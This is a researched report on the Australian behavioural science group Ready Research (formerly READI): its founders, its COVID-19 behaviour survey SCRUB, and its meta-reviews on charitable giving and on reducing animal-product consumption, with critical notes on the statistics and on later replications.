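# Ready Research: its founding, its people and its behavioural science work before AI risk

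## What is Ready Research, and who started it?

Ready Research is a small Australian group that applies behaviour science to large social problems. Alexander Saeri, Peter Slattery and Michael Noetel started it in 2019 as a volunteer project alongside their paid jobs, and until 2022 they called it the Rapid Effective Action Development Initiative, or READI. Emily Grundy was working with them by 2020. In its early years the group reviewed the evidence on how to persuade people to give to charity and to eat fewer animal products. Its members also ran a large survey of how Australians behaved during the COVID-19 pandemic, though they did most of that work as university employees. In late 2022 they began to turn towards the risks of artificial intelligence.

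Behaviour science draws on psychology, economics and other social sciences to understand, predict and change what people do. A behaviour scientist might ask why people forget to wash their hands when they mean to, and then test whether a reminder helps. BR-UK (2025), a British research hub, defines behavioural research broadly, as systematic investigation that advances knowledge about behaviour. It counts volunteers as behavioural researchers, as well as people who do the work for a wage or a degree.

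Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The economist Reinstein (2021) writes in *Effective Altruism* that the movement's founders drew on philosophy, economics and other academic fields, and that it has a substantial pool of money for research, practical programmes and advocacy. Much of what effective altruists want from the public is a change in behaviour, such as donating more, choosing better charities or eating differently, so a behaviour scientist who joins the movement has plenty to study.

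### The founding

The clearest account of how the group began is Saeri's profile in the December 2022 issue of the EA Behavioral Science Newsletter, which Slattery produced with several helpers. Saeri wrote that he co-founded Ready Research, then called READI, with Slattery and Noetel in 2019. Slattery also lists himself as a co-founder on LinkedIn, and Money on the Mind's *Interview with Peter Slattery* introduces him as one. Only Saeri's account identifies Noetel as a founder. Noetel did not mention the group in his own newsletter profile earlier in 2022, but nobody has contradicted Saeri.

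The group's earliest work fits the date. READI's 2020 summary, *What works to promote charitable donations?*, calls the group's review of research on charitable giving "our first project". Saeri, Slattery and colleagues (2026) report in the journal version of that review, *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, that they first searched the research databases on 17 July 2019, so the project was under way by the middle of that year. (The paper came out in 2022, and Cambridge University Press put it online in 2026.)

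Whether Grundy helped found READI is less clear. In June 2020, the Monash University outlet Monash Lens published *SCRUB project digs deep into people's COVID-related behaviours*, an article about the pandemic survey. It named Slattery and Saeri as the survey's lead researchers, alongside Noetel and Grundy, and credited all four with founding the survey. But it said only that they were "also involved in" READI, whose name it spelled out in full and which it described as a global group of researchers. No source calls Grundy a founder of READI, and Saeri's list of founders has three names.

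### The four researchers

Saeri trained as a social psychologist at the University of Queensland, where he wrote an honours thesis (2010) on how Facebook users protect their privacy and a doctoral thesis (2015), *Collective action by outsiders to group conflict and inequality*. In 2018 he joined BehaviourWorks Australia, a behaviour change unit at Monash University in Melbourne that does applied research and consulting for government departments and large organisations. His work there included the pandemic survey, a free toolkit for scaling up behaviour change programmes, and a project to identify the behaviours that matter most for reaching net zero emissions.

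Slattery has a first degree in applied psychology from Heriot-Watt University, a master's in information systems from University College Cork, and a PhD in information systems from the University of New South Wales, awarded in 2016. His thesis explained how charities and others use websites to encourage volunteering and philanthropy, a topic close to READI's first. He told Money on the Mind that during his master's he had asked himself whether he could use new communication technologies "to persuade for good". He also helped set up Effective Altruism Australia, which raises money for programmes in the developing world.

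Slattery started at BehaviourWorks in late 2017, working inside two New South Wales Government offices in Sydney, mostly on environmental behaviour. He says he learned how governments make policy, and also that he lacked the background, patience and project management skills to thrive there. In late 2018 he moved to a wider range of topics, with more rapid research reviews and more freedom to start his own projects. READI began in 2019.

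Noetel worked as a performance psychologist before he became an academic. According to his profile in the EA Behavioral Science Newsletter, he helped athletes perform under pressure and company boards make good decisions in crisis exercises. He then moved into research, motivated by effective altruism. He studied motivation, learning and teaching, and the use of evidence in decisions. He also offered to help others with systematic reviews, which find and assess all the research on a question using a stated, repeatable search. Systematic reviews became READI's main product. Noetel was at the Australian Catholic University in 2020 and still gave it as his address in early 2022. He later moved to the University of Queensland.

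Grundy was at Deakin University when Monash Lens wrote about the team in June 2020. By about mid-2021 she had joined BehaviourWorks, where, according to READI, she and Saeri were the main people running the pandemic survey. She also led READI's second review, on animal products. Neither account lists her degrees.

From then on three of the four had the same employer, and the affiliations listed on their work don't reliably show whose project it was. In the journal paper on charitable giving, Saeri, Slattery and Grundy each listed both BehaviourWorks and READI. When READI announced the animal products review, the same three appeared under BehaviourWorks alone, although READI presented the review as its own.

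### Volunteers beside full-time jobs

BehaviourWorks sells research to governments and other organisations, so its projects usually need a client, and the questions that interested effective altruists did not always have one. That is probably the main reason the founders wanted a second outlet. BehaviourWorks Australia came close to giving this reason in a staff profile, where it wrote that Slattery had set up Ready Research "to pursue critical but neglected research topics".

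Slattery also advised young behaviour scientists to try side projects, because people can find out what they like and do well without first having to get someone to pay them for it. He thought volunteering with an experienced researcher could be worth far more in the long run than a bad job with immediate pay. READI offered junior researchers that kind of opportunity. For the charitable giving review, the group recruited volunteers and trained them in research methods and writing, according to Ready Research's *Research Summary*. It also convened an advisory group of charity experts and practitioners, who commented on the research plan and on how to spread the results. People who wanted to lead a project, supervise one or gain experience on one could add their names to a database of collaborators.

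The journal paper on giving, which has 17 authors, gives a fair picture of who took part. Seven listed other Australian universities, and three worked for organisations in the effective altruism movement (Giving What We Can, Rethink Priorities and The Life You Can Save). One, Michael Zorker, listed only READI. Nine of the 17, including Saeri, Slattery and Grundy, also worked on the animal products review, which had 23 contributors. So the group had a pool of returning contributors, and new recruits and outside specialists joined for each project.

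This work used very little money. Saeri and colleagues report no funding for the giving study, apart from an arrangement in which Australian university libraries pay to make papers free to read. The members' university posts presumably helped, since the team searched Scopus, PsycINFO and Web of Science, which normally require a subscription. Otherwise the work depended on people's time, and none of the published accounts includes the number of hours.

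The giving review also took about three years from first search to publication. READI released a short version covering 14 earlier reviews in 2020, repeated its search in March 2021, and published the finished paper, covering 21, in 2022. Peer review and the second search account for part of that time. The pandemic survey could not have waited so long. According to Slattery, it started as a READI project, then received pilot funding from a Monash institute and later funding from the Victorian Government through BehaviourWorks. Volunteers could start such a project, but the team needed paid staff to run it every few weeks for more than a year.

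Ready Research borrowed from software developers to organise its work. The page of its academic arm lists Asana, an online task manager, and Scrum, a method in which a team plans and finishes its work in short, fixed periods. Members analysed data in R, a statistical programming language, and used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, so that outsiders could follow their work.

### From READI to Ready Research

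The group changed its name between March and June 2022. On 28 March, Grundy published a plain-language summary of the animal products review, *What interventions influence animal-product consumption?*, under the old name, READI. When Slattery posted the summary of the giving review on 24 June, the group was "Ready Research (formerly the Rapid Effective Action Development Initiative)". Neither post gives a reason for the change, but the new name keeps the sound of the old acronym.

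Also on 24 June, Slattery created an entry for the group on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The edit history of the entry, *Ready Research* (2022), shows that he first described the group as volunteers who conduct behaviour science research, then reworded the entry on 19 December to say that the group "provides research, training, and communication services".

The change from volunteer group to service provider was less complete than the wording suggests. Saeri had called Ready Research a volunteer group in the newsletter less than two weeks before the edit. Slattery's LinkedIn profile still described it as a group of volunteers after he had taken a research post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Most likely the group began to offer services while its members kept volunteering on other projects.

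Ready Research later divided its work between an academic arm, which Noetel leads from the University of Queensland, and a separate research consulting team. The page describing this arrangement is undated, but it must be later than early 2022, when Noetel was still at the Australian Catholic University. The academic arm's stated aims are to help people make important decisions, improve global health, and reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The page also includes a guide to writing a PhD proposal, which suggests that research students were to do some of the work. In 2021 READI was already advertising PhD scholarships with Noetel for projects in psychology, health, education and institutional decision-making.

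Neither the EA Forum entry nor the academic arm's page lists a funder for Ready Research or its legal form, such as a company, a charity or an association. A research team inside a university does not need its own legal form, but a consulting team normally needs a legal body to sign its contracts. Neither source identifies the body that signed for Ready Research.

Its present activity is also hard to judge. The EA Forum's *Ready Research* entry lists fifteen posts, from March 2022 to December 2023, the last being Grundy's beginner's guide to setting priorities. Slattery and Grundy wrote five each, Saeri three and Noetel two. The lack of later posts on one website is weak evidence that the group has stopped, particularly because its members also publish through universities. Saeri's current EA Forum profile still lists Ready Research as an affiliation, after MIT FutureTech (a research group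 that studies computing and AI) and the University of Queensland.

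## What did the founders' COVID-19 survey measure and find?

The pandemic survey grew out of a pledge campaign. In March 2020 Slattery took time off work to help with Stand Against Corona, a website where people promised to wash their hands, cover their mouths, stay home, and phone or video-call anyone vulnerable. On 17 March, in *Requesting support for the StandAgainstCorona pledge*, he asked effective altruists to sign and share the pledge, which more than 500 people had already signed. He argued that even a small commitment makes people more likely to act, that people are strongly influenced by what they see others do, and that social media could spread each pledge to many more people. The campaign was also an experiment to find out which psychological drivers public health messages should use.

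A pledge site attracts only people who are willing to sign, so it can't show how everyone else is behaving. According to Monash Lens, Slattery changed his plan in mid-March, when governments were putting out a lot of information and he wanted to help them see how different groups responded to it. The new project was the Survey of COVID-19 Responses to Understand Behaviour, or SCRUB. It began that month, though he was still recruiting signers for the pledge on 17 March.

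### Whose project was it?

Innovations for Poverty Action's *Survey of COVID-19 Responses to Understand Behaviour (SCRUB)*, an entry dated 6 May 2020, names READI as the implementing organisation (with the last word of its name wrong) and BehaviourWorks as a partner. But BehaviourWorks Australia's *Covid-19 SCRUB survey waves 1 and 2*, from about the same time, describes BehaviourWorks as already leading the Australian part. Its parent body, the Monash Sustainable Development Institute, had paid for the second wave, and the Victorian Government was to pay for later ones. Neither account names a funder for the first wave, which fits Slattery's recollection that SCRUB began as a READI project.

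Monash's later accounts leave out READI. Monash University's *Survey of COVID-19 Responses to Understand Behaviour (SCRUB)* credits BehaviourWorks with setting up the survey. Most likely, READI members started SCRUB as volunteers and BehaviourWorks then took over the Australian part with the same people in charge. Slattery spoke for the survey in 2020 as lead researcher. A later page, BehaviourWorks Australia's *Survey of COVID-19 Responses to Understand Behaviour*, lists Saeri as the team's leader.

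SCRUB appears to be the only public health project to carry READI's name. Stand Against Corona belonged to a separate coalition of citizens, businesses and charities, and the other health research members did for their universities was not READI's work.

### How the survey worked

The team built SCRUB on COSMO, a pandemic survey from the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO). They ran it as a "living survey", with a new round of online questions, called a wave, every few weeks. Some people took part once, giving a snapshot of the public at that moment. Others came back for later waves, which in principle lets researchers check whether individuals changed.

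Each questionnaire covered what people were doing to avoid the virus, what helped or stopped them, what they believed, and their age, gender and location. The team revised the questions between waves as the pandemic changed and policymakers sent feedback. This kept the survey useful to government, but it prevented some comparisons because the second wave left out several questions from the first. The public reports also compare waves without separating returning respondents from new ones, so a small shift between waves may reflect a change in who answered.

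The team published the results on an interactive public dashboard, and Slattery told Monash Lens that they shared all the underlying code and data. He said they put practical impact ahead of journal publications. The data may have been less open than he suggested. Isaac, Cheng and colleagues (2021), who were not on the SCRUB team, analysed the May 2020 answers in *Associations of the Initial COVID-19 Lockdown on Self-Reported Happiness and Worry* but wrote that they could not make their data public because of participants' details. Their analysis used postcodes, which the SCRUB team may have removed from the public files.

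Published totals for the survey range from 4,000 to more than 20,000 because they come from different dates. Innovations for Poverty Action counted more than 4,000 people in 40 countries after two waves. The total had passed 5,000 when the third wave's results came out. In June, *SCRUB project wave 4* (Grundy, Slattery and colleagues) reported more than 6,000 completed surveys, but the number of people was lower because many responded more than once. The later BehaviourWorks page lists more than 20,000 surveys. Much of the early total came from Australia, where Isaac and colleagues had data from 1,593 adults in May alone. That leaves an average of roughly 90 people for each of the other countries over three waves.

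The team recruited Australians through an outside panel and snowball sampling, in which people pass a survey on by email and social media. According to Scott, Saul and colleagues (2021), in *The introduction of a mandatory mask policy*, the team aimed in each round for 1,000 people in Victoria and 700 elsewhere in Australia, representative by age, gender, and city or regional address. This looks like quota sampling, where researchers fill a sample until it matches the population on chosen traits, though Scott and colleagues don't use the term. *COVID-19 is rapidly changing*, another Australian survey from March 2020, used the same general approach, with a market research company filling quotas for age, gender and state.

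Victoria, which was paying for the survey, made up nearly 60 per cent of the target sample but only about a quarter of Australia's population. A simple average of all the answers would have given Victorians far too much weight. The public reports from August and September 2020 describe representative national samples of about 1,000 people. The team therefore probably kept a national sample separate from the extra Victorians, although the reports don't explain how.

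Quotas also don't correct for traits they don't cover. In the May data, 71 per cent of respondents had an undergraduate degree, an equivalent qualification or a postgraduate degree. People who are interested in COVID-19 may also be more willing to answer questions about it, and people tend to overstate behaviour that others approve of. *Knowledge, Attitude, and Self-Reported Practice Towards Measures for Prevention of the Spread of COVID-19 Among Australians*, a parallel survey, lists both as possible problems with its own results. Both apply equally to SCRUB and would probably make Australians look more careful than they were.

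### What Australians said they were doing

Most respondents said they followed the main health advice. In the second wave (21 April to 4 May 2020), men reported protective behaviours less often than women, by 2 to 7 percentage points depending on the behaviour, and adults under 30 reported them least often. The WHO had fallen from the second-most trusted authority in the first wave to the least trusted. BehaviourWorks advised policymakers not to attribute information to the WHO unless they had to.

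The third wave (12 to 17 May) included questions about COVIDSafe, the government's new contact-tracing phone app. Slattery, Buckland and colleagues found in *Wave 3 SCRUB Covid-19 survey* that 56 per cent of respondents used it in public only sometimes, rarely or never. In June the figure was 53 per cent. Such low self-reported use is fairly believable, because people had little reason to understate their use of an app the government was promoting.

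The comparisons between states are less reliable. Slattery and colleagues reported that regular use of the app ranged from 36 per cent in South Australia to 48 per cent in New South Wales. South Australia has about 7 per cent of the national population, so its proportional share of the 1,593 people in the May data would be about 110, which gives a margin of error of about nine points either way. The age results have the same weakness. People over 70 used the app most and people in their sixties least, but such a sharp difference between neighbouring groups could easily be chance.

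The same wave also covered barriers to following the advice. Of the people who stayed home only sometimes, rarely or never, 45 per cent said that believing nobody else was doing it got in their way (Monash Lens gives 46 per cent). Only 9 per cent said they lacked the resources to stay home. Of those who did not often wash their hands properly, 35 per cent blamed forgetting and 26 per cent blamed other people not doing it. These percentages describe only the minority who weren't following the advice, though Slattery and colleagues sometimes write as if the figures covered all Australians.

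The team based its suggestions on the barriers people reported. It proposed more reminders, such as stickers and signs, to address forgetting. To counter the belief that others weren't staying home, it proposed telling people, truthfully, that most Australians were. Both suggestions are sensible, but when someone picks a reason from a list, that doesn't prove that removing it would change their behaviour. The team said it was also testing interventions, which would be a better guide, but the wave reports give no results from those tests.

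By August, commentators were blaming new outbreaks on people tiring of the rules. Grundy, Mangiarulo and Slattery argued in *SCRUB COVID-19 Survey Wave 7* that their data undermined this explanation. Of 967 Australians who answered between 6 and 12 August, 65 per cent said they were following the rules as closely as a month before and 28 per cent said more closely. People were judging their own conduct, so this is weak evidence against complacency. More usefully, the survey found that 88 per cent often or always kept their distance in public, at school or at work, but only 73 per cent did so with family and friends at private gatherings. A common reason for not doing so was thinking that those people were safe.

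In late September, Slattery and Grundy reported in *SCRUB findings Round 9* that 44 per cent of 1,000 respondents said they could keep following the rules for as long as it took. Only 8 per cent said they would not accept a vaccine, but this was a prediction, because none was yet available to them.

### People with symptoms

The results that drew national news coverage were about people who went out despite having cold or flu symptoms. They came from the eighth wave, which 1,003 people answered between 31 August and 4 September 2020. BehaviourWorks released them on 29 September, and newspapers were still covering them in October. Slattery and Grundy found in *SCRUB COVID-19 findings Round 8* that among people with symptoms in the past week, 36 per cent had spent time in a public place, 18 per cent had gone to work in person and only 27 per cent had taken a COVID-19 test.

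Slattery told newsGP, in *Many symptomatic Australians not staying home or getting testing*, that the share of people with symptoms who got tested had almost doubled from 15 per cent in the seventh wave. He added that three in four still chose not to get tested. The share had been 30 per cent in the fourth wave, in June, so the three figures of 30, 15 and 27 per cent show no clear trend.

Small samples could explain much of the change in these figures. In the fourth wave, only 6 per cent of respondents had symptoms. Slattery and Grundy don't give the share for the eighth wave, but if it was similar, about 60 people had symptoms and 11 of them went to work. The testing figure would then have a margin of error of about 11 points. In the fourth wave, 47 per cent of people with symptoms had gone to work, far more than in August or September. Tighter restrictions could also explain part of that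 drop.

A comparison with another survey also suggests caution. Tsirtsakis (2020), in *More than eight-in-10 symptomatic people not getting tested*, compared the seventh wave with FluTracking, a system in which volunteers report their symptoms online, and described the two as in line. But 50 per cent of people with symptoms went untested in FluTracking, compared with 85 per cent in SCRUB. The dates were a few weeks apart and FluTracking's volunteers may have been unusually careful, but the gap is too wide to call agreement. Both surveys do support the claim that many people with symptoms weren't getting tested.

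The survey found that 81 per cent of respondents followed the rules often or always. SBS's *Three-quarters of Australians with symptoms are not getting tested for coronavirus* and Times News Group's *Survey reveals Australians' reactions to COVID symptoms* (2020) both overstated this result, reporting that 81 per cent always followed the rules.

### Journal papers from the data

At least two peer-reviewed papers used SCRUB answers. In one, Isaac and colleagues studied happiness and loneliness near the end of the first lockdown. Average happiness was 6.5 out of 10, and people over 60 were happier than people under 30. After adjusting for age, sex, education and location, people who worried about becoming lonely scored about 1.6 points lower on happiness than those who didn't. Data from one point in time can't show whether the worry made people unhappy or unhappiness made them worry. The paper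 lists scores of 1 to 4 as worry, even though 7 on the scale means worrying a lot. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, because the results run in the expected direction.

Scott and colleagues, who included Saeri and Grundy, studied the order that made masks compulsory in Melbourne from late on 22 July 2020. They found that daily cases in Victoria went from doubling about every 16 days to halving about every 30 days, with the change beginning about eight days after the order. They used SCRUB data to help show that people had started wearing masks. On 20 July, 44 per cent of Melbourne respondents said they often or always wore one in public, and on 26 July every respondent said they always did.

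That second figure is weak evidence because only 18 people answered in the last three days of the survey. The question was also about the past seven days, so people answering on 26 July should have included days before the order, but Scott and colleagues assumed that respondents had described only the day they answered. Pooling the days gives a smaller rise, from 56 per cent before the order to 71 per cent after it. Better evidence comes from mid-August, when about 93 per cent of 1,313 Victorians surveyed said they always wore a mask.

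In April 2023 the journal *PLOS ONE* published an *Expression of Concern* (2023), a formal warning that falls short of a retraction. Its editors noted that the Victorian sample fell from 704 people before the order to 104 after it and might not represent the population. In the same notice, Scott and colleagues corrected a chart that showed nobody outside Victoria wearing a mask on the last two days, when nobody outside Victoria had answered the survey on those days. The editors' main criticism was that the study could not establish that masks caused the fall in cases, and that its conclusions were too strong. The researchers replied that they stood by their conclusions. The August figures make the rise in mask wearing hard to doubt, but how much it contributed to the fall in cases remains uncertain.

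### Did the government use the results?

The team gave the Victorian Government a detailed report on the third wave, and Monash University says the results of each wave circulated throughout the government in 2020 and 2021 to support its policy responses. BehaviourWorks Australia also says, in *COVID-19 media outreach*, that it was advising Victorian policymakers. The government presumably found the survey useful, since it kept paying for it and helped to revise its questions.

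These accounts all come from the university that ran SCRUB, and none includes an example of a decision that changed because of it. The survey may well have influenced the wording or targeting of health messages, which was its main purpose, without any public record of this. SCRUB's mask data did not shape the mask order, because the government announced the order on 20 July, the first day of the first survey round to include a question about wearing masks.

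## What did the group learn about giving, diet and effective altruism?

READI first studied what makes people give more to charity. Economists, psychologists and marketing researchers had all worked on the question, and by 2019 several of them had published systematic reviews, most covering a single tactic. So the team wrote a meta-review, a systematic review of other systematic reviews. A meta-review can cover far more research than a review of individual studies, but it depends on the quality of the earlier reviews and misses any tactic that nobody has reviewed.

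### From 2,294 records to one number

Saeri and colleagues registered their plan in advance, then searched four databases in 2019 and 2021. They looked for papers that combined words for giving, such as "donate" and "philanthropy", with words for types of review. The searches found 2,294 different records. Two people checked each title and abstract, which left 60 papers to read in full, and the team kept 21. Most of the rejected papers were reviews without a systematic method. Ten others mixed donations with other kinds of helping, so the team couldn't separate the results.

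The evidence grew from 985 studies and about 1.5 million people in READI's 2020 summary to 1,339 studies and more than 2.1 million people in the 2022 paper. These totals make the evidence look broader than it is. The 1,339 figure appears to add up the number of studies in each review, so a study included in two reviews would be counted twice. A third of the studies come from one review of dictator games, experiments in which one person receives some money and can give part of it to someone else. About two-thirds of the participants come from one review of tax deductions, and the team could not include that review in its main calculation.

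That calculation was a meta-meta-analysis, which combines the averages from several meta-analyses, each of which averages the results of many studies. Fifteen of the 21 reviews included a meta-analysis of donations. The reviews used different units, so Saeri and colleagues converted the results to the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. When a result was for something expected to reduce giving, such as hiding the donor's identity, the team reversed its sign so that it counted in favour of doing the opposite.

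The average across 23 pooled effects was small (r = 0.08, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.12). Squaring r gives the share of the variation a factor accounts for, so a typical tactic accounts for less than 1 per cent of the differences in how people give.

Ready Research also put this another way, saying that a tactic picked at random would lead 1 person in 21 to give, or to give more. It didn't explain the conversion, but the figure fits a common method if 20 in every 100 people would have given anyway and the tactic raises that to about 25. The result depends heavily on how many would have given anyway. If only 2 in 100 would have, the same r adds about one donor for every 110 people asked. At that rate, a charity that writes to a million people would gain about 9,000 donors, but a small one might not notice the difference.

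The pooled average is also a poor guide to any particular tactic, because about 85 per cent of the variation in the results came from differences between reviews.

### What raised donations

Saeri and colleagues organised the tactics using a model of eight drivers of giving by the philanthropy researchers René Bekkers and Pamala Wiepking. The team could calculate a useful average for four of the drivers.

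| Driver | Average r | What raised donations | What did little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of need | 0.16 | Asking for an odd sum; describing a needy recipient; showing one person in need | |
| Efficacy (the sense that a gift makes a difference) | 0.11 | Seeing someone else donate | Films, games or songs with a generally helpful message |
| Costs and benefits | 0.08 | Tax deductions (not part of the average) | Matching donations; asking for a large sum and then a smaller one |
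| Reputation | 0.06 | Having real people watch | Pictures of watching eyes |

The evidence on a fifth driver, altruism, mainly concerned whether people give less to causes that the government already funds. In experiments, an extra dollar of government money reduced private giving by 64 cents. In surveys and financial records, it was associated with a 6-cent increase. This difference is a good reason to be careful with the other laboratory results. The team found no reviews that clearly fitted the remaining three drivers: being asked, feeling good about giving, and personal values.

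Saeri and colleagues' main recommendations were that charities should focus on individual beneficiaries, make donations more visible, describe the impact of a gift, and obtain and advertise tax-deductible status. The last recommendation was based on evidence that tax deductions raised donations by $1.44 for each dollar of deduction. Few studies had tested whether advertising the deduction helps, but the team assumed that it would.

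The largest effect came from a tactic outside the four, asking for an odd sum such as 17 cents. This made people more likely to give (r = 0.27), apparently because it interrupted their habit of refusing and made them ask why. The largest request in those experiments was $3, so nobody knows whether asking for $1,017 would work better than asking for $1,000. The paper's main text reports that the tactic also clearly increased the size of gifts, but its table of reviews reports no effect on size.

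The effect of telling people that "even a penny will help" depends on which outcome is measured. The phrase made people more likely to give (r = 0.22), partly because it made the cause seem needier, but it also made the average gift smaller (r = -0.23) because very small gifts now seemed acceptable. The two effects nearly cancelled out. When a reader asked about total donations, READI quoted the underlying review, which had compared 18 pairs of groups. The average total was 49.07 with the phrase and 46.04 without it (presumably in dollars, since the samples were American), a difference that could easily be chance. A charity that wants new donors to contact again might still use the phrase, but a charity that needs money this month has little reason to use it.

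The group gave mixed advice on this point. READI listed the phrase among the supported tactics in 2020, but the 2022 paper listed it among those that don't work consistently. Ready Research's summary of that paper still recommended asking for very small amounts, such as one cent.

Saeri and colleagues rated their certainty as low for every effect, using GRADE, a standard system for rating confidence in a body of evidence. Many of the reviewers had not checked the quality of the studies they included or looked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones. Many tactics had only been tried in laboratories or with sums under $10. Given the low ratings, Saeri and colleagues were too generous in calling some tactics robust.

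### How well has the advice lasted?

Most of the four recommendations look weaker now than they did in 2022, and some of the evidence against them comes from one of the researchers whose model the team used. In *Eight Mechanisms, Seventeen Years Later*, Bekkers (2024) described an effort to identify which findings about giving other researchers had replicated. He and five colleagues released a working paper in July 2026, which Lake (2026) summarised for fundraisers in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*. Fewer than 1 per cent of publications on giving were replications, and about 60 per cent of those reached the same conclusion as the original.

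According to Lake, following the advice to focus on a single beneficiary did not increase giving in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. Public recognition of donors did not reliably increase giving either, and sometimes reduced it.

The advice to describe a gift's impact has mixed support. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman combined 416 results from 124 papers in two meta-analyses, one on empathy and one on effectiveness. People who thought a donation would be effective gave more (r = 0.42), but when researchers changed how effective a donation appeared, giving hardly changed (r = 0.03, interval -0.10 to 0.17). The first result may arise because generous people think well of the charities they support. Only the second bears directly on whether a charity can raise more by rewriting its appeal. Bekkers and his colleagues found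 that donors give more when overheads are low or when their gift is likely to push a campaign over its target, so some kinds of information about impact may still help.

The evidence that tax deductions increase giving has held up best. Philanthropy Roundtable's *How Tax Policy Affects Charitable Giving* pooled 52 studies and found that donations rose by $1.30 for each extra dollar of tax benefit, fairly close to the $1.44 in the earlier review. The Roundtable is an American association of donors, so it has an interest in the result, but Bekkers and his colleagues also found that tax incentives work, though the effect was weaker than in older studies. Governments set the tax rules, so a charity that already has deductible status can only advertise it.

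The meta-review was probably wrong about donation matching. Ready Research listed it under "What didn't work" because a review of dictator games had found only a small rise in giving, which could have been due to chance. In a newer meta-analysis of experiments, Clochard, Imai and colleagues found that giving responds strongly to matching. A 1 per cent fall in the cost of giving raised donations by about 2.4 per cent when the subsidy was a match and 0.7 per cent when it was a rebate. The gap was smaller outside the laboratory. The original result was too uncertain to show that matching fails, so Ready Research should have called it unproven.

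Seeing other people donate had one of the larger effects in the meta-review (r = 0.22), and Ready Research estimated that it would influence 1 person in 7. *Social Norms and Charitable Giving* (Chapman, Spence and colleagues, 2026) pooled 113 samples from 22 countries to test how much people's sense of what others do or approve of affects their giving. It found a similar effect (r = 0.18), but the effect appeared only in published studies and in those whose researchers had not registered their plans in advance. That pattern usually means that results showing no effect went unreported. The effect was also stronger for norms that people already held than for norms that someone presented to them, and fundraisers can only present norms. The estimate of 1 person in 7 is therefore probably far too optimistic.

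The newer work does support the team's scepticism about pictures of eyes. It also confirms that asking people face to face reliably raises money, an effect the meta-review could not assess because no suitable review existed.

The Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, includes the paper by Saeri and colleagues among its fundraising guides. Each tactic is worth checking against the later replications before use.

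### Eating fewer animal products

READI's second meta-review covered ways to change how much meat, dairy and eggs people eat. For *Interventions that influence animal-product consumption* (2022), Grundy, Slattery and colleagues searched five databases in February 2020, along with reports from outside academic journals. They screened 11,989 records, read 72 papers in full and kept 18 reviews. Twelve covered ways to reduce consumption. The other six covered ways to increase dairy consumption, and the team included them in case the same methods could work in reverse.

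The team had planned another meta-meta-analysis, but only two of the 18 reviews contained a meta-analysis and few gave effect sizes for individual studies, so it switched to vote counting. For each tactic, the researchers counted how many studies pointed towards lower consumption, whatever the size of the effect, and tested whether the result differed from an even split.

The evidence was strongest for information about the environmental impact of meat. Ten of 11 studies pointed towards lower consumption, a result that would be unlikely (p = .012) if the information had no effect. For information about health, 8 of 10 did, which chance could more plausibly explain. Social norms and smaller meat portions each had 4 of 4, but if a tactic had no effect, four studies would still all point the same way one time in eight. Neither of the two studies of financial incentives pointed towards lower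 consumption.

Vote counting treats a tiny reduction and a large one as equal, and gives a study of 50 people the same weight as a study of 5,000. It also had little chance of detecting an effect in this paper, because a kind of intervention needs at least six studies to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, even when they all find an effect in the same direction. Only 5 of the 20 kinds of intervention had that many.

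A more serious problem is that many studies measured what people intended to eat rather than what they ate. One of the better reviews in the set found that, in virtual settings, information about the consequences of eating meat reduced people's intentions to eat it, but found no evidence that the information changed what they ate. READI's plain-language summary mentioned "actual or intended consumption" and the poor quality of the evidence. But it also gave each tactic a confidence rating based on the number of supporting studies, with eight or more rated "high". The summary explained that these ratings were relative, though a busy reader could easily miss that.

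The meta-review was more useful for showing how little research supported some popular ideas. Five reviews discussed making plant-based meals the default in restaurants, but all five relied on the same study. Six discussed text-message reminders to eat less red meat, with only two studies between them. Someone who read only the reviews would think both ideas had much more support than they did.

The reviews were often poor. Grundy and colleagues checked them against AMSTAR 2, a standard quality checklist for systematic reviews, and found that 11 of the 18 had not assessed the risk of bias in the studies they covered. Most of the research also came from rich Western countries. Free tastings increased dairy consumption more reliably than nutrition education did. The team suggested that free samples might work for plant-based foods too, but READI called this highly speculative because none of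 the dairy reviews had examined those foods.

A stricter study by Green, Smith and Mathur (2025) has since found more discouraging results. Maya Mathur had also worked on READI's meta-review. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* included only randomised trials that measured what people ate at least a day later. Across 112 interventions and about 87,000 people, the average reduction was 0.07 standard deviations, equivalent to an r of about 0.035 and less than half the average effect in the giving review. Interventions aimed only at red and processed meat reduced consumption of those meats by 0.25 standard deviations, but people may have replaced them with chicken or fish. The two studies are compatible, since most of the tactics that Grundy and colleagues called promising may well reduce consumption slightly.

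Faunalytics' *Reducing Animal Product Intake* summarised the meta-review for animal campaigners, and Rethink Priorities cited it when releasing a database of research on the same subject. One of the review's contributors listed Rethink Priorities as his employer, so the organisation already had a link to the work. Neither account mentions a campaign that changed because of the review.

Ready Research named Noetel as the lead of the meta-review on giving, and READI listed him as a contributor to the one on diet, but neither published paper lists him as an author. Both list a Michael Zorker as the last author. None of these sources explains the discrepancy.

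### Research and guides for effective altruists

The two reviews were for anyone who wanted to raise money or change diets, but the group's members also produced work specifically for the effective altruism movement. In 2021 Slattery tried to get more use out of the giving review by turning its sources into a database. He announced it in *Announcing and seeking feedback on the READI philanthropy database project*, with help from Reinstein and from Luke Freeman of Giving What We Can. Users could download its records, just under 1,000 in total, as a file for reference-management software. Slattery did not expect fundraisers to open the file, so he wrote short social media posts for them about individual findings. He planned to run the project for three months before deciding whether it was worth more time.

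One researcher objected to the project's focus on giving in general. Effective altruists mainly want people to give to better charities, and this researcher thought new experiments on that question would do more good than collecting old studies. Slattery had argued in his announcement that there was little research on effective giving, that most findings about ordinary fundraising also apply to effective charities, and that a broader database would reach more people. Another researcher partly agreed with Slattery, because effective charities can use general fundraising techniques too.

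The objection is still strong. The EA Behavioral Science Newsletter later carried an abstract by Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene, who wrote that the most effective charities do hundreds of times more good than typical ones. If the ratio is even 100 to 1, moving 1 per cent of someone's donations to the better charity does about as much good as doubling everything they give. The average tactic in READI's meta-review falls well short of doubling donations. Asking for an odd sum might come close, but researchers had tried that only with requests of up to $3. When Caviola and Greene let donors split a gift between a favourite charity and one that experts recommended, donations to effective charities rose by 76 per cent.

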